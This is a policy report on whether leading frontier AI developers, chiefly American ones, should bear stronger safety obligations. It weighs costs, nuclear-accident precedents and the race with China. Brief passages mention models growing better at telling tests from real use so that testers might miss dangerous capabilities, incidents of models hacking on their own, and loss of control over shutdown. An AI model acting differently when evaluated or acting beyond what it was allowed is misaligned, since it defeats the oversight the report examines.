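# Stronger safety obligations for the leaders in frontier AI: the argument, current practice and the options

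## Who leads in frontier AI, and what a safety obligation is

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering scientific questions, while a narrow one does a single task, such as recognizing faces. A few companies, most of them American and some Chinese, build frontier models. A safety obligation is a duty on such a company, or on a government, to prevent, test for, report or pay for harm from AI. Some obligations are company promises, and others are law. Legislators, researchers and the companies themselves disagree about how far these duties should go and whether promises are enough.

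The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls frontier AI "a moving relative benchmark". An unchanged model can drop out of the category when a better one appears, so any rule for frontier models needs a way to update which models it covers.

### The leading companies in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, hold the top places in frontier AI. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. On November 17, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, when the firm launched the current version of the index,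 Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places and Google's best model scored 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The order also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The exact order hardly matters for safety obligations, and a rule aimed only at the top-ranked company could change its target every few weeks. Other American developers rank behind the three, and the Center for American Progress names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them.

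Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, so its developer cannot recall it after release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, leads this group. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, on December 3 Kimi was about three months behind the American frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The comparison excludes unreleased models. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models then available for download in late October.

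Computing hardware is spread far less evenly than test scores. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The two countries lead on either measure, in the sense that their companies build frontier AI, with China some months behind.

### Three kinds of risk

The usual classification of AI risks comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which sorts them into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. The report is an assessment by more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations.

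Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Because its weights are public, no company can withdraw it from a criminal who has a copy.

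An AI system can malfunction without anyone misusing it, by failing or behaving in ways its developer did not intend. The consequences range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down the system. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. But their evidence ended in December 2025, and they added that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers might miss a dangerous capability. By late summer the Center for American Progress was citing numerous disclosed incidents of models hacking on their own as a reason for Congress to act. Those incidents fall short of loss of control, but they are more serious than invented facts.

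Systemic effects arise from widespread use, even when every system works as its maker intended. The standard example is work. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for people early in their careers in exposed occupations such as writing. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" for something else, namely large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

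Most existing and proposed obligations deal with the first two kinds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. All the American state bills in it cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI system commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. They set a high threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. None of these rules address harms like that of the young copywriter who cannot find a job. This omission seems defensible because a developer can test whether a model could help make a weapon, but no test of a single model will show how a whole industry's products affect the labor market.

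### Why a developer spends too little on safety

A developer collects the revenue from an early release, but much of any harm falls on people who were never its customers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

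Suppose, for illustration, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales and reduce the expected harm from its model (the size of the damage times its probability) by $300 million. If the developer would bear a fifth of that harm, through lawsuits and departing customers, the month would save it $60 million and cost it $100 million. It therefore releases the model now, although the people the model might hurt would have gained far more from the testing than the testing cost.

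In general, a developer takes a precaution only if its cost to the developer, *c*, is less than *s* × *h*, where *h* is the expected harm that the precaution removes and *s* is the share of that harm that the developer bears. On this simple account, the precaution is worth taking for society whenever *c* is less than *h*, so nobody takes the worthwhile precautions that cost more than *s* × *h*.

Competition widens the gap because it raises *c*. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Governments that see AI as a source of national strength can face similar pressure from other countries. An obligation could narrow the gap by raising *s* or lowering *c*. Making developers pay for harm raises *s*, but only up to the amount they can pay. Requiring every competitor to do the same month of testing lowers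 *c*, because a company no longer loses customers to rivals that skip that month.

The argument has limits. Users also lose when a useful product arrives a month late, and their loss may exceed what they would have paid for it, so a full account must weigh that loss against the harm avoided. For a model that might make spelling mistakes, the delay is probably not worthwhile. The case for intervention is strongest where the harm is severe and falls on outsiders. Several leading developers have also adopted common safety measures voluntarily, though Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work over time. The argument's weakest point is *h*, which nobody can estimate well for frontier AI. A government therefore risks imposing a useless rule if it acts early, or acting too late to prevent the damage if it waits for proof.

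### Five questions to ask of any obligation

"Stronger safety obligations" can mean anything from a press release to a ban. Five questions help distinguish them, and US aircraft certification provides an example answer to each.

| Question | US aircraft certification |
|---|---|
| Whom does the rule bind? | The company that applies for approval of a design, normally the manufacturer |
| What triggers the duty? | A new type of aircraft, or a major change to an approved one |
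| What must the company do? | Show by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published airworthiness standards |
| Who checks? | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the work to specialists whom the manufacturer employs |
| What follows a breach? | An uncertified type cannot enter airline service; for a certified one the FAA can order repairs, seek fines or ground every aircraft of the type |

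The fourth answer has caused the most trouble. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft, which it had certified itself, and did not let it carry passengers again until November 2020. A congressional inquiry partly blamed delegation, because Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had not always passed problems on to it. A rule that looks complete on paper can still fail when the checker depends on the company.

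Frontier AI is harder to fit into the table, first because it is harder to decide what should trigger an obligation. A new type of aircraft is easy to recognize, but for AI, legislators have to choose between the model, its use, and the company behind it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for the company. Its main example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Around the time the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Its strength came from newer training methods and from the extra computation it used while answering, neither of which a threshold on training compute measures well.

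Rules on use avoid that problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think they can be just as burdensome, because they impose compliance costs on everyone who adopts the technology. They would instead regulate any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing exceeds a set amount. Such a rule could also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as an insider who sabotages the company's safety systems. A small firm with a cheap but dangerous model would escape the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan would presumably reply that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and that only five to ten American firms build them, which holds as long as frontier systems stay expensive.

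The third question, what the company must do, also has a vaguer answer than in aviation. Under US rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet offer robust numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. They add that developers' safety frameworks, the published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. The rules instead require procedures. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine of its cases: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. A developer can do all four and still release a dangerous model, so more depends on whoever judges the quality of the work.

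No standard external audit of safety frameworks existed when Bengio and colleagues wrote, and they cite a study that found companies had kept some earlier voluntary commitments much better than others. If an obligation is just a promise, a company that breaks it may suffer only some damage to its reputation.

### The main kinds of option

Governments and companies can combine several instruments, as aviation does. The name of an instrument is a poor guide to its force. The Center for American Progress, for example, argues that Washington's "voluntary" arrangement for new models already works as licensing, because companies have seen what the government can do to one of them. The main kinds are these:

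- In a self-commitment, a company publishes a safety framework or signs a pledge, and largely decides for itself whether it has kept its word.
- A disclosure rule makes the developer publish its framework or its test results, often with sensitive parts blacked out.
- Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell an authority about a serious failure within a fixed time, which CSIS gives as 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act.
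- In an external audit, an outside body checks whether the developer does what it has promised or what the law requires.
- Government testing lets a public body look for dangerous capabilities before release, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department does by agreement with several companies.
- Licensing forbids a company to release a model, or even to develop it, without government approval.
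- Liability makes the developer pay for harm, either when it was careless or, under strict liability, whether or not it was.
- Under an international agreement, governments accept common duties for themselves or their companies and need some means of telling whether the others comply.

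## Whether the leading country loses most when AI fails

If a serious AI failure would cost the leading country more than any other, that country has a selfish reason to accept stronger safety obligations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, made this argument about the United States twice in 2025. In March, its *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* compared AI to nuclear power, whose growth slowed after a few accidents, and warned that one large disaster could turn Americans against AI in the same way. The full version in the online journal Just Security adds that a similar slowdown in AI could let China overtake the United States. In November, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, called risk management a condition of lasting American leadership.

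Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

- The leader has the most AI in use, so a failure disrupts more of its economy.
- It has the most money invested in AI.
- Its models are the most valuable ones to steal.
- Its AI industry is the largest that a public backlash could stall.

"Most" here means the largest loss in dollars. A small country might lose a larger share of its income, but whether an expensive precaution pays for itself depends on the dollar amount.

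### What the leader has at stake

Investment is the easiest of these to measure. Egan and colleagues report $109.1 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024, almost 12 times the Chinese figure. The comparison leaves out government money, which matters more in China. Spending has risen steeply since. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a 2026 paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and thinks it could eventually pass a trillion. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so each $300 billion is about 1% of it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, a 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls AI the driving force behind the US economy. That is a judgment, but a sudden stop in spending on this scale would slow growth.

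The evidence on use is less clear. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but a data center in Virginia can serve a bank in Nairobi, so the location of computing power doesn't show who depends on it. A country that builds no frontier models can still run its hospitals and banks on them, and it may have more trouble repairing those models than the country that built them.

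The premise about theft rests more on reasoning than on data. A thief who could take any model would presumably take the best one, and secrecy has failed before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project leaked critical information to foreign powers in the middle of a war. If its model were stolen, the leader would lose part of its advantage, and criminals could use the model against anyone. The advantage may not last long anyway. If the best open-weight models stay about three months behind the frontier, as Raschka measured in December 2026, a rival can wait that long and download a comparable model for free.

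That leaves public backlash, on which CNAS relies most. Aytbaev, Grigoriev and colleagues (2020) report that American support for nuclear power fell from a record 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By 1984, according to CNAS, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of it. AI starts with much less public support. McGuire reports that 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones, and that only 10% of Americans are more excited than concerned.

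These numbers could mean that the industry has so little goodwill left that a disaster would quickly bring on the backlash. They may also mean that dislike does not stop investment, since companies built the industry to its present size while people were already wary of it. A 2024 Pew survey, which Egan and colleagues cite, found that twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country as expected it to help. So far voters have not acted on this worry, and McGuire concedes that AI is not on Gallup's list of the issues that matter most to them.

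Politicians who wanted to act after a disaster would have drafts at hand. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national halt to data center construction until strong regulations exist. McGuire expects that the longer Congress waits, the more likely it is that a crisis will produce hasty rules, which could fail to protect people and still cripple American companies. On this view, the harm from a backlash comes less from public anger than from bad laws that Congress passes in a hurry, and those laws hurt careful developers as well as careless ones.

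### How a runner-up could overtake the leader

Jackson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the public's mood. In Jackson's account, the first country to build very advanced AI starts to receive continuing benefits rather than a one-time prize, and it also starts to suffer harms from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Its long-run gain is the total benefits minus the total harms over the years, so a country that arrives later but handles the risks better could end up ahead.

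Drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, Jackson suggests that some of those losses are unavoidable. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small failures combine in ways no designer can foresee, so some accidents will happen despite any safety devices. AI agents are now entering systems of this kind, and they act faster than people can intervene. The leader meets unfamiliar accidents first, while latecomers can learn from its mistakes. The leader also has debts from the development race to pay off.

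Jackson illustrates the point with a notional case in which the runner-up gets the same yearly benefits as the leader, starts later, and has costs that are 5% lower. The algebra is short. Let *b* be the yearly benefit, *c* the leader's yearly cost and *T* the head start in years. After *t* years the leader has accumulated *t*(*b* − *c*) and the runner-up (*t* − *T*)(*b* − 0.95*c*). The two are level when

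*t* = *T*(*b* − 0.95*c*) / 0.05*c*.

How long the runner-up takes to draw level depends heavily on how dangerous AI turns out to be. As an invented example, suppose the head start is two years and the yearly benefit is 100. If accidents and disruption cost the leader 90 a year, the runner-up draws level after about six and a half years. If they cost 50, it takes 42 years, and if they cost 10, it takes more than 350. If the leader's costs exceed its benefits, at 102 a year for example, it loses 2 a year for as long as it carries on, while the runner-up gains a little over 3 a year.

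So a small advantage in managing risk decides the race only if AI's harms nearly cancel out its benefits. Jackson does not claim that they do today, and describes the incidents so far as having done fairly little harm, mostly to the people who caused them. The argument is more useful as a reason to prepare for such a future than as a prediction of it.

It also supports a somewhat different policy from the one CNAS has in mind. Jackson thinks resilience depends less on how companies develop models than on how people deploy them, and wants action from infrastructure operators, local governments and ordinary firms as well as the federal government. A power company that can run its grid by hand for a week would lower *c* without any new duty on developers. Still, requiring developers to test models or report incidents quickly would lower *c* for everyone who uses those models, and few other measures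 would reach so many users at once.

### What accidents did to nuclear power

CNAS associates the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. It also reports that after the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before Three Mile Island, though its wording could also mean before Chernobyl.

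CNAS attributes the first figure only to "statistical analysis". The most likely source of both figures is *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2012), a study of 129 countries between 1965 and 2000 by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, though the link is not certain. *Nuclear Inertia* (Fuhrmann 2011), his magazine article about the same research, describes the data, which cover nearly 75 accidents and the place and date of every nuclear plant built in those years, the latter from International Atomic Energy Agency records. The data also include each country's wealth, energy security and capacity to produce energy.

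*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that Fuhrmann used a logit model, which here estimates how a country's circumstances change the probability that it builds a reactor. Fuhrmann represented the two famous accidents with on-off variables. If these are the source of the CNAS figures, the 72% is a fall in the estimated probability that a country would build a reactor, with its wealth and energy needs held constant, rather than a fall in the number of reactors built.

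Because a switch of this kind flips for every country on the same date, it also picks up any other worldwide change at about that time that the model leaves out. Much else was changing around 1979. Green, in *Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima kill nuclear power?*, quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who notes that American reactor orders fell from 41 in 1973 to zero in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Csereklyei adds that construction starts worldwide had been falling since 1977. Electricity demand had also fallen short of forecasts. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, and Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* puts the actual need at about 500.

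Other researchers have used different data and reached different results. Csereklyei looked at capacity under construction. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) covers when countries acquired their first sizable reactor. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, examines the politics after Chernobyl.

| Study | Countries and years | Finding on accidents |
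|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | 129 countries, 1965–2000 | Major accidents cut the chance of construction, especially in democracies and in countries with no earlier nuclear investment |
| Csereklyei | 31 countries, 1965–2009 | No worldwide effect from Three Mile Island; a negative one from Chernobyl, which faded in some regions after 10 to 30 years |
| Brutschin and colleagues | 79 countries, 1950–2018 | Accidents played only a minor part in keeping nuclear power out of new countries |
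| Makarin and colleagues | A panel of countries, with the United States and Britain in detail | An immediate and permanent slowdown after Chernobyl, which democracies drove |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies address different questions. Brutschin and colleagues found that a country was likely to get its first reactor if it had a large economy, fast-growing electricity demand and good relations with a supplier. By the early 1990s, few countries without reactors met those conditions, and an accident cannot deter a country from building a reactor it could never have afforded. Because the study is about first reactors, it also provides little evidence about countries that already had dozens.

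The Three Mile Island figure is nevertheless hard to rely on, because Csereklyei found no worldwide effect and American orders had dried up before the accident. The evidence on Chernobyl is stronger. Three of the four studies find that it slowed construction, though only one reports a fall as large as 90%. A severe accident with casualties is therefore a better model of the danger for AI than a frightening accident without them.

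Inside the United States, Three Mile Island may have done more damage. Utilities canceled nearly 100 reactor orders after it, Csereklyei reports, and did not start building any new reactors for about 30 years. The accident probably contributed, but nobody can say how many of those orders would have survived high interest rates and weak demand without the accident. Csereklyei's regressions, however, show no significant effect of interest rates or inflation.

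The accident killed nobody, which makes the case awkward for CNAS's argument. Egan and colleagues point out that the reactor's containment worked as its designers intended. If a country can prevent the harm and still face the backlash, then safety measures that limit damage protect it less than the argument assumes. Part of the panic came from confusion. Csereklyei mentions an evacuation order that the authorities issued because of a false radiation report and later withdrew. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had also opened two weeks before the accident. A government can prepare for such confusion by rehearsing what to do and say in the first hours of an incident, and Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with AI companies for that purpose.

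The backlash against nuclear power also depended on groups that could exploit public fear. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy. AI has many opponents, including people who expect to lose their jobs and people who live near proposed data centers, but it has no established rival industry that would sell the substitute, as coal and gas companies did. This might make a backlash slower to organize, though a large enough disaster could cause one without lobbyists.

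### Who paid for the accidents

An accident in one country can damage the industry in others, which complicates the argument from the leader's losses. A careful country therefore cannot protect its industry with its own rules alone. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. After Chernobyl, Italy closed all four of its plants. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, Germany shut down all 17 of its reactors, although none of them was at risk from a comparable tsunami.

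Germany also had domestic reasons. Its government had decided on a phase-out in 2000 and later let the reactors run longer, so Fukushima revived a policy that many Germans already wanted. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that closing half of the plants cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, because other power stations burned more fossil fuel and polluted the air. Worldwide, nuclear capacity fell from 370 gigawatts in 2010 to below 350 by 2013, according to GZERO Media's *Forty years since Chernobyl, is nuclear energy more essential than ever*.

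The physical damage crossed borders as well. About 70% of the fallout from Chernobyl landed in Belarus, which had no nuclear power station. In 1991 Belarus spent 22% of its national budget dealing with the consequences.

Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the world has lost 318 million years of life since 1986, 141 million of them in the United States, because it burned fossil fuels in place of reactors that it did not build. They warn against taking the numbers literally, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the missing reactors might have caused. By these rough figures, the United States, which has the most reactors, bore a little under half of the loss from an accident at a Soviet plant. Egan and colleagues note that American safety standards would never have allowed that plant's design.

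This supports the claim that the leader loses most, but with a major qualification. The leader loses most because its industry is the largest, whether or not its own companies caused the accident. If people react to an AI disaster as they did to nuclear reactor accidents, American companies would suffer heavy losses even if the disaster began with a Chinese open-weight model, and strict American rules would not have prevented it. The United States and China therefore each have a stake in how carefully the other's companies work.

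Research on nuclear power gives some reason to doubt that the leading country loses most. Fuhrmann found that accidents deterred newcomers more than countries already invested in nuclear power. Csereklyei found that countries building reactors tended to keep building them. Similarly, a country with hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers will not readily abandon them. After an AI disaster, projects might stop first in countries that are only starting to build an AI industry. The leader could still lose more money than these newcomers, because a small slowdown in a very large industry costs more than the end of a small one.

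### A break-even example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a country $10 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2% to 1%. Each year, the measure is worth 1% of the losses a disaster would cause, so its value depends on whose losses are counted.

| Who counts the loss | Loss in a disaster | Yearly value of the measure | Result after paying $10 billion |
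|---|---|---|---|
| The leading country | $1 trillion | $10 billion | Breaks even |
| A country that would lose half as much | $500 billion | $5 billion | Loses $5 billion a year |
| The whole world, including the leader | $4 trillion | $40 billion | Gains $30 billion a year |

The argument from higher costs is sound to the extent that the leader can justify a precaution that a less exposed country would reject. But self-interest gives the leader no reason to pay more than $10 billion. If the only measure that achieved the same reduction cost $25 billion, the leader would reject it, although the world would gain a net $15 billion a year. Like a developer that bears only part of the harm from its model, the leader bears a quarter of the world's loss and so makes about a quarter of the effort that would be worthwhile for the world. This is why safety in one country counts as a public good for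 the others.

The measure is worth less to the leader if failures abroad can also harm it, as Chernobyl harmed other countries. Suppose that half of the 2% chance comes from foreign systems, and that the $10 billion measure halves only the domestic part. The total chance then falls from 2% to 1.5%, so the measure is worth $5 billion to the leader, which is less than it costs. It would be worthwhile again if it also made foreign systems safer, for instance if other governments copied it.

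Whether the measure is worth its cost also depends on a probability that nobody knows. Reactor engineers could at least count years of operation, but no AI disaster on this scale has happened, and the break-ins that AI models carried out in 2026 did far less than a trillion dollars of damage. A government that thinks the measure cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point will find it ten times too expensive. The calculation is useful mainly because people who use it have to state which number they disagree about.

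### When everyone loses, and when a government can hide its losses

Asking which country loses most makes little sense for the worst disasters. An engineered pandemic would spread beyond the country whose model helped design the virus, and a loss of control might harm every country alike. The leader would then be no more exposed than other countries, so its exposure could not justify stronger obligations.

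A precaution can be worth its cost to a country that would lose no more than others, provided its own loss would be large enough. When American agencies judge safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. A pandemic that killed a million Americans would therefore be a loss of about $13 trillion, and a $10 billion measure would be worth its cost to the United States alone if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one in 1,300. The leader's position is special in such cases because its companies build the models, so it can regulate them before release, while most other governments can only prepare for the consequences.

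A harder objection is that some governments can suppress bad news. Fuhrmann found that accidents had the largest effect in democracies, and Makarin and colleagues found that democracies drove the slowdown after Chernobyl. They also note that China has recently built reactors in four to six years each, while American projects have run far over budget or stopped halfway. If a government's main loss from an AI disaster comes from public anger, the Chinese government, which controls its press, has less to fear than the American one. Suppose that $400 billion of the leader's $1 trillion loss came from a backlash. A government that could prevent the backlash would value the measure at $6 billion and would not buy it.

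Censorship does not reduce the other $600 billion and can increase it. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling people living near Chernobyl what had happened, and they could not protect themselves in that time. Swedish monitors soon detected the radiation and traced it to the Soviet Union, and Soviet news had to admit the accident within two days of it happening. A cyberattack by a runaway Chinese system would be just as visible to the foreign banks it hit. A failure inside a Chinese ministry might stay hidden, though, so the objection holds for accidents of that kind. CNAS has therefore given Washington a stronger reason to act than it has given Beijing.

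Both CNAS texts also assume that a disaster would slow AI down, but it might speed AI up. People tend to want less of a technology after an accident, but better weapons after an attack. After Three Mile Island, American utilities canceled dozens of reactor orders, while the US Navy kept building nuclear submarines. If criminals or a hostile state used AI to shut down a power grid, Congress might well spend more on AI for defense, and the companies that sell it would prosper.

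A faster race would still harm the countries in it. AI Frontiers, which opposes a race to superhuman AI, expects governments under such pressure to cut corners on safety and work in secrecy, which would prevent outside researchers from helping to find faults. It also warns that China might attack American data centers if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive military advantage. In the break-even example, a race that raised the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 3% would add $10 billion a year to the leader's expected losses, even if its AI companies reported record sales.

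## Whether stronger obligations would cost the leader its lead

The most common objection to stronger safety obligations is that they slow only the country that adopts them. A Chinese developer could keep releasing models while its American competitors waited for test results. If the wait lasted longer than the American lead, the most capable systems would come from China, whose government might use them for repression and take fewer precautions. The rule would then make the world less safe even if every American company obeyed it.

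A ChinaTechNews article, *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), quotes President Trump's post of September 21, 2026, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and reports that he later told the United Nations that the administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned in June that overregulation could cost the country a lead of only six to nine months, as Moriarty reports in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). The Wilson Center's *Ten Steps to Win the AI Race* favors balanced rules but warns that overly restrictive ones would give an autocracy an edge over democracies. The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about lost innovation. Writing for Cato, Londono (2026) recommends light rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and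 notes that heavier ones would have to survive a presidential veto.

The companies' position is less clear. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Four months later, the company's chief executive asked for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which still warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers but called building it too fast reckless. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf also notes that Anthropic was leading commercially at the time, and the leader has the least to lose from a slowdown that applies to everyone.

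Whether stronger obligations would make the leader lose its lead depends on how much money and time they require, how much of the work companies already do, how long the lead is, and how rivals respond.

### What testing costs

Two published estimates put the cost of testing at well under 1% of the cost of training a model. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) prices a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations at about $235,000. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that two nonprofit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries.

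| | Wilson | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $235,000 | $25 million |
| Cost of training | $191 million (Google's Gemini); $78 million (OpenAI's GPT-4) | $25 billion to $75 billion (a forecast for GPT-6) |
| Testing as a share of training | 0.12%; 0.3% | 0.1% or less |

Alexander's estimate of testing costs is about a hundred times Wilson's, but forecast training costs had grown by an even larger factor. Both authors favor safety rules, and neither estimate comes from a company's accounts. However, people who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. Alexander added another 1% for external audits and a way to verify where chips are, which might be required later.

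To see how a 2% rise in training costs would affect the lead, Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times China's computing power and that this put it one to two years ahead. If training cost 2% more, an American company could afford a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best instead of 10 times. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the loss is log 1.02 / log 10, or 0.9%, of the one to two years, which is three to six days.

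### What the percentage leaves out

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's premises but rejects his calculation, which holds only if a company can keep its safety staff separate from everyone else. It argues that no organization can do this. Engineers wait for sign-offs, managers avoid projects that might cause trouble, and talented recruits go to employers with less paperwork. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 legal staff make up 2.5% of the 80,000 employees but slow the business by much more than that.

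This is a good objection to treating the payroll as the whole cost, but it does not provide a better estimate. Strange Loop Canon also concedes that Facebook presumably keeps its lawyers because they prevent something worse. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centers, which would cost far more than 1%. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the computing power used in a training run, and the cost of a cap rises with every data center a company builds.

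The amount a company spends on meeting a safety obligation is a poor measure of how much the obligation delays it. A company could spend $100 million on testers who work alongside the training team and lose no time, or spend almost nothing and wait two months for an official's approval.

The percentages also overstate the extra cost wherever companies already do the work. Strange Loop Canon observes that the major developers already pay for evaluations, monitoring and research on model behavior, partly because customers want products that follow instructions. For such a company, a duty to test adds mainly paperwork and little safety. The safety benefit comes from testing by competitors that would otherwise have skipped it. Companies may also act before a law requires it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic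 has taken toward them.

### How long the lead is

The American lead in computing power is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site's computing power was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

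Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Counting only the uncertainty about Horinger, the range is 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

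National figures point the same way as the pair of buildings, which is too small a sample to compare the countries on its own. Dan Wang writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, which agrees with the shares of 72% and 10% that Bogaart and colleagues reported. The gap in chip production is wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

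The lead in the models themselves is much shorter, and estimates of it vary. In December, Raschka measured a three-month lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew because a month passed without a better open model. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for 2026. Barry puts the lag in hacking skills alone at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

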